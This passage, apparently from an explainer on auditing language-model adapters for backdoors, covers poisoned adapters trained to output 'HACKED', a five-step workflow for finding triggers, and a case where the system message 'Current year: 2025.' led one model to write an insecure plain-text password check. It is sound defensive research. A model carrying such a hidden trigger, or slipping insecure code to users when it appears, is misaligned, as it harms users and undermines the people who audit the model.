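Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also examined adapters trained to say "HACKED". They took the top singular direction of the attention output matrix and checked whether the 20 vocabulary tokens closest to it included any related to that word. When 5 per cent of the training data was poisoned, the first related token ranked about fifth on average. At 1 per cent, usually none of the 20 was related. This method can reveal the backdoor's output but not its trigger, though knowing the output makes it easier to recognise a successful trigger.

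### A sensible order of work

An auditor can start with cheap checks and use their results to narrow the expensive ones:

1. **Examine the update.** Find which matrices changed, then compute the gains and how much of the output is constant on ordinary prompts. If there are comparable adapters from the same training method, a whole-adapter classifier can help decide how much effort to spend.
2. **Look for the behaviour.** Truncate and amplify the update, and have the model write user messages and free text. Even a vague theme reduces the number of triggers to try.
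3. **Collect candidate triggers.** Score the vocabulary in early layers, then rank a corpus that includes text on any themes found so far. Read the highest single results as well as the common patterns.
4. **Search from the best candidates.** Starting from a phrase that partly works is more promising than starting from random tokens.
5. **Test what the search finds.** Run each candidate with the adapter on and off, vary it slightly, and try it on an unrelated adapter. Candidates that survive are worth the causal tests on the read component.

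The last step matters because language models respond to many small changes in a prompt. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the system message "Current year: 2025." repeatedly made one model write a login function that insecurely compared plain-text passwords. The model used hashed passwords when the message was removed, when its colon was deleted, or when the year was changed to 2026. This was the Game of Life model, and the message wasn't its official trigger, although the behaviour looked like a backdoor. A candidate trigger for the second model failed a simpler check because it produced the same kind of response in the first model.

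An unsuccessful search doesn't show that the adapter is safe. If a million ordinary transcripts contain no trigger, the 3/n rule suggests that fewer than about three in a million similar transcripts would contain one. This bounds how often the trigger is likely to appear by accident, but an attacker can send it at any time. If that risk is unacceptable, the auditor should reject the adapter or retrain it from trusted data.
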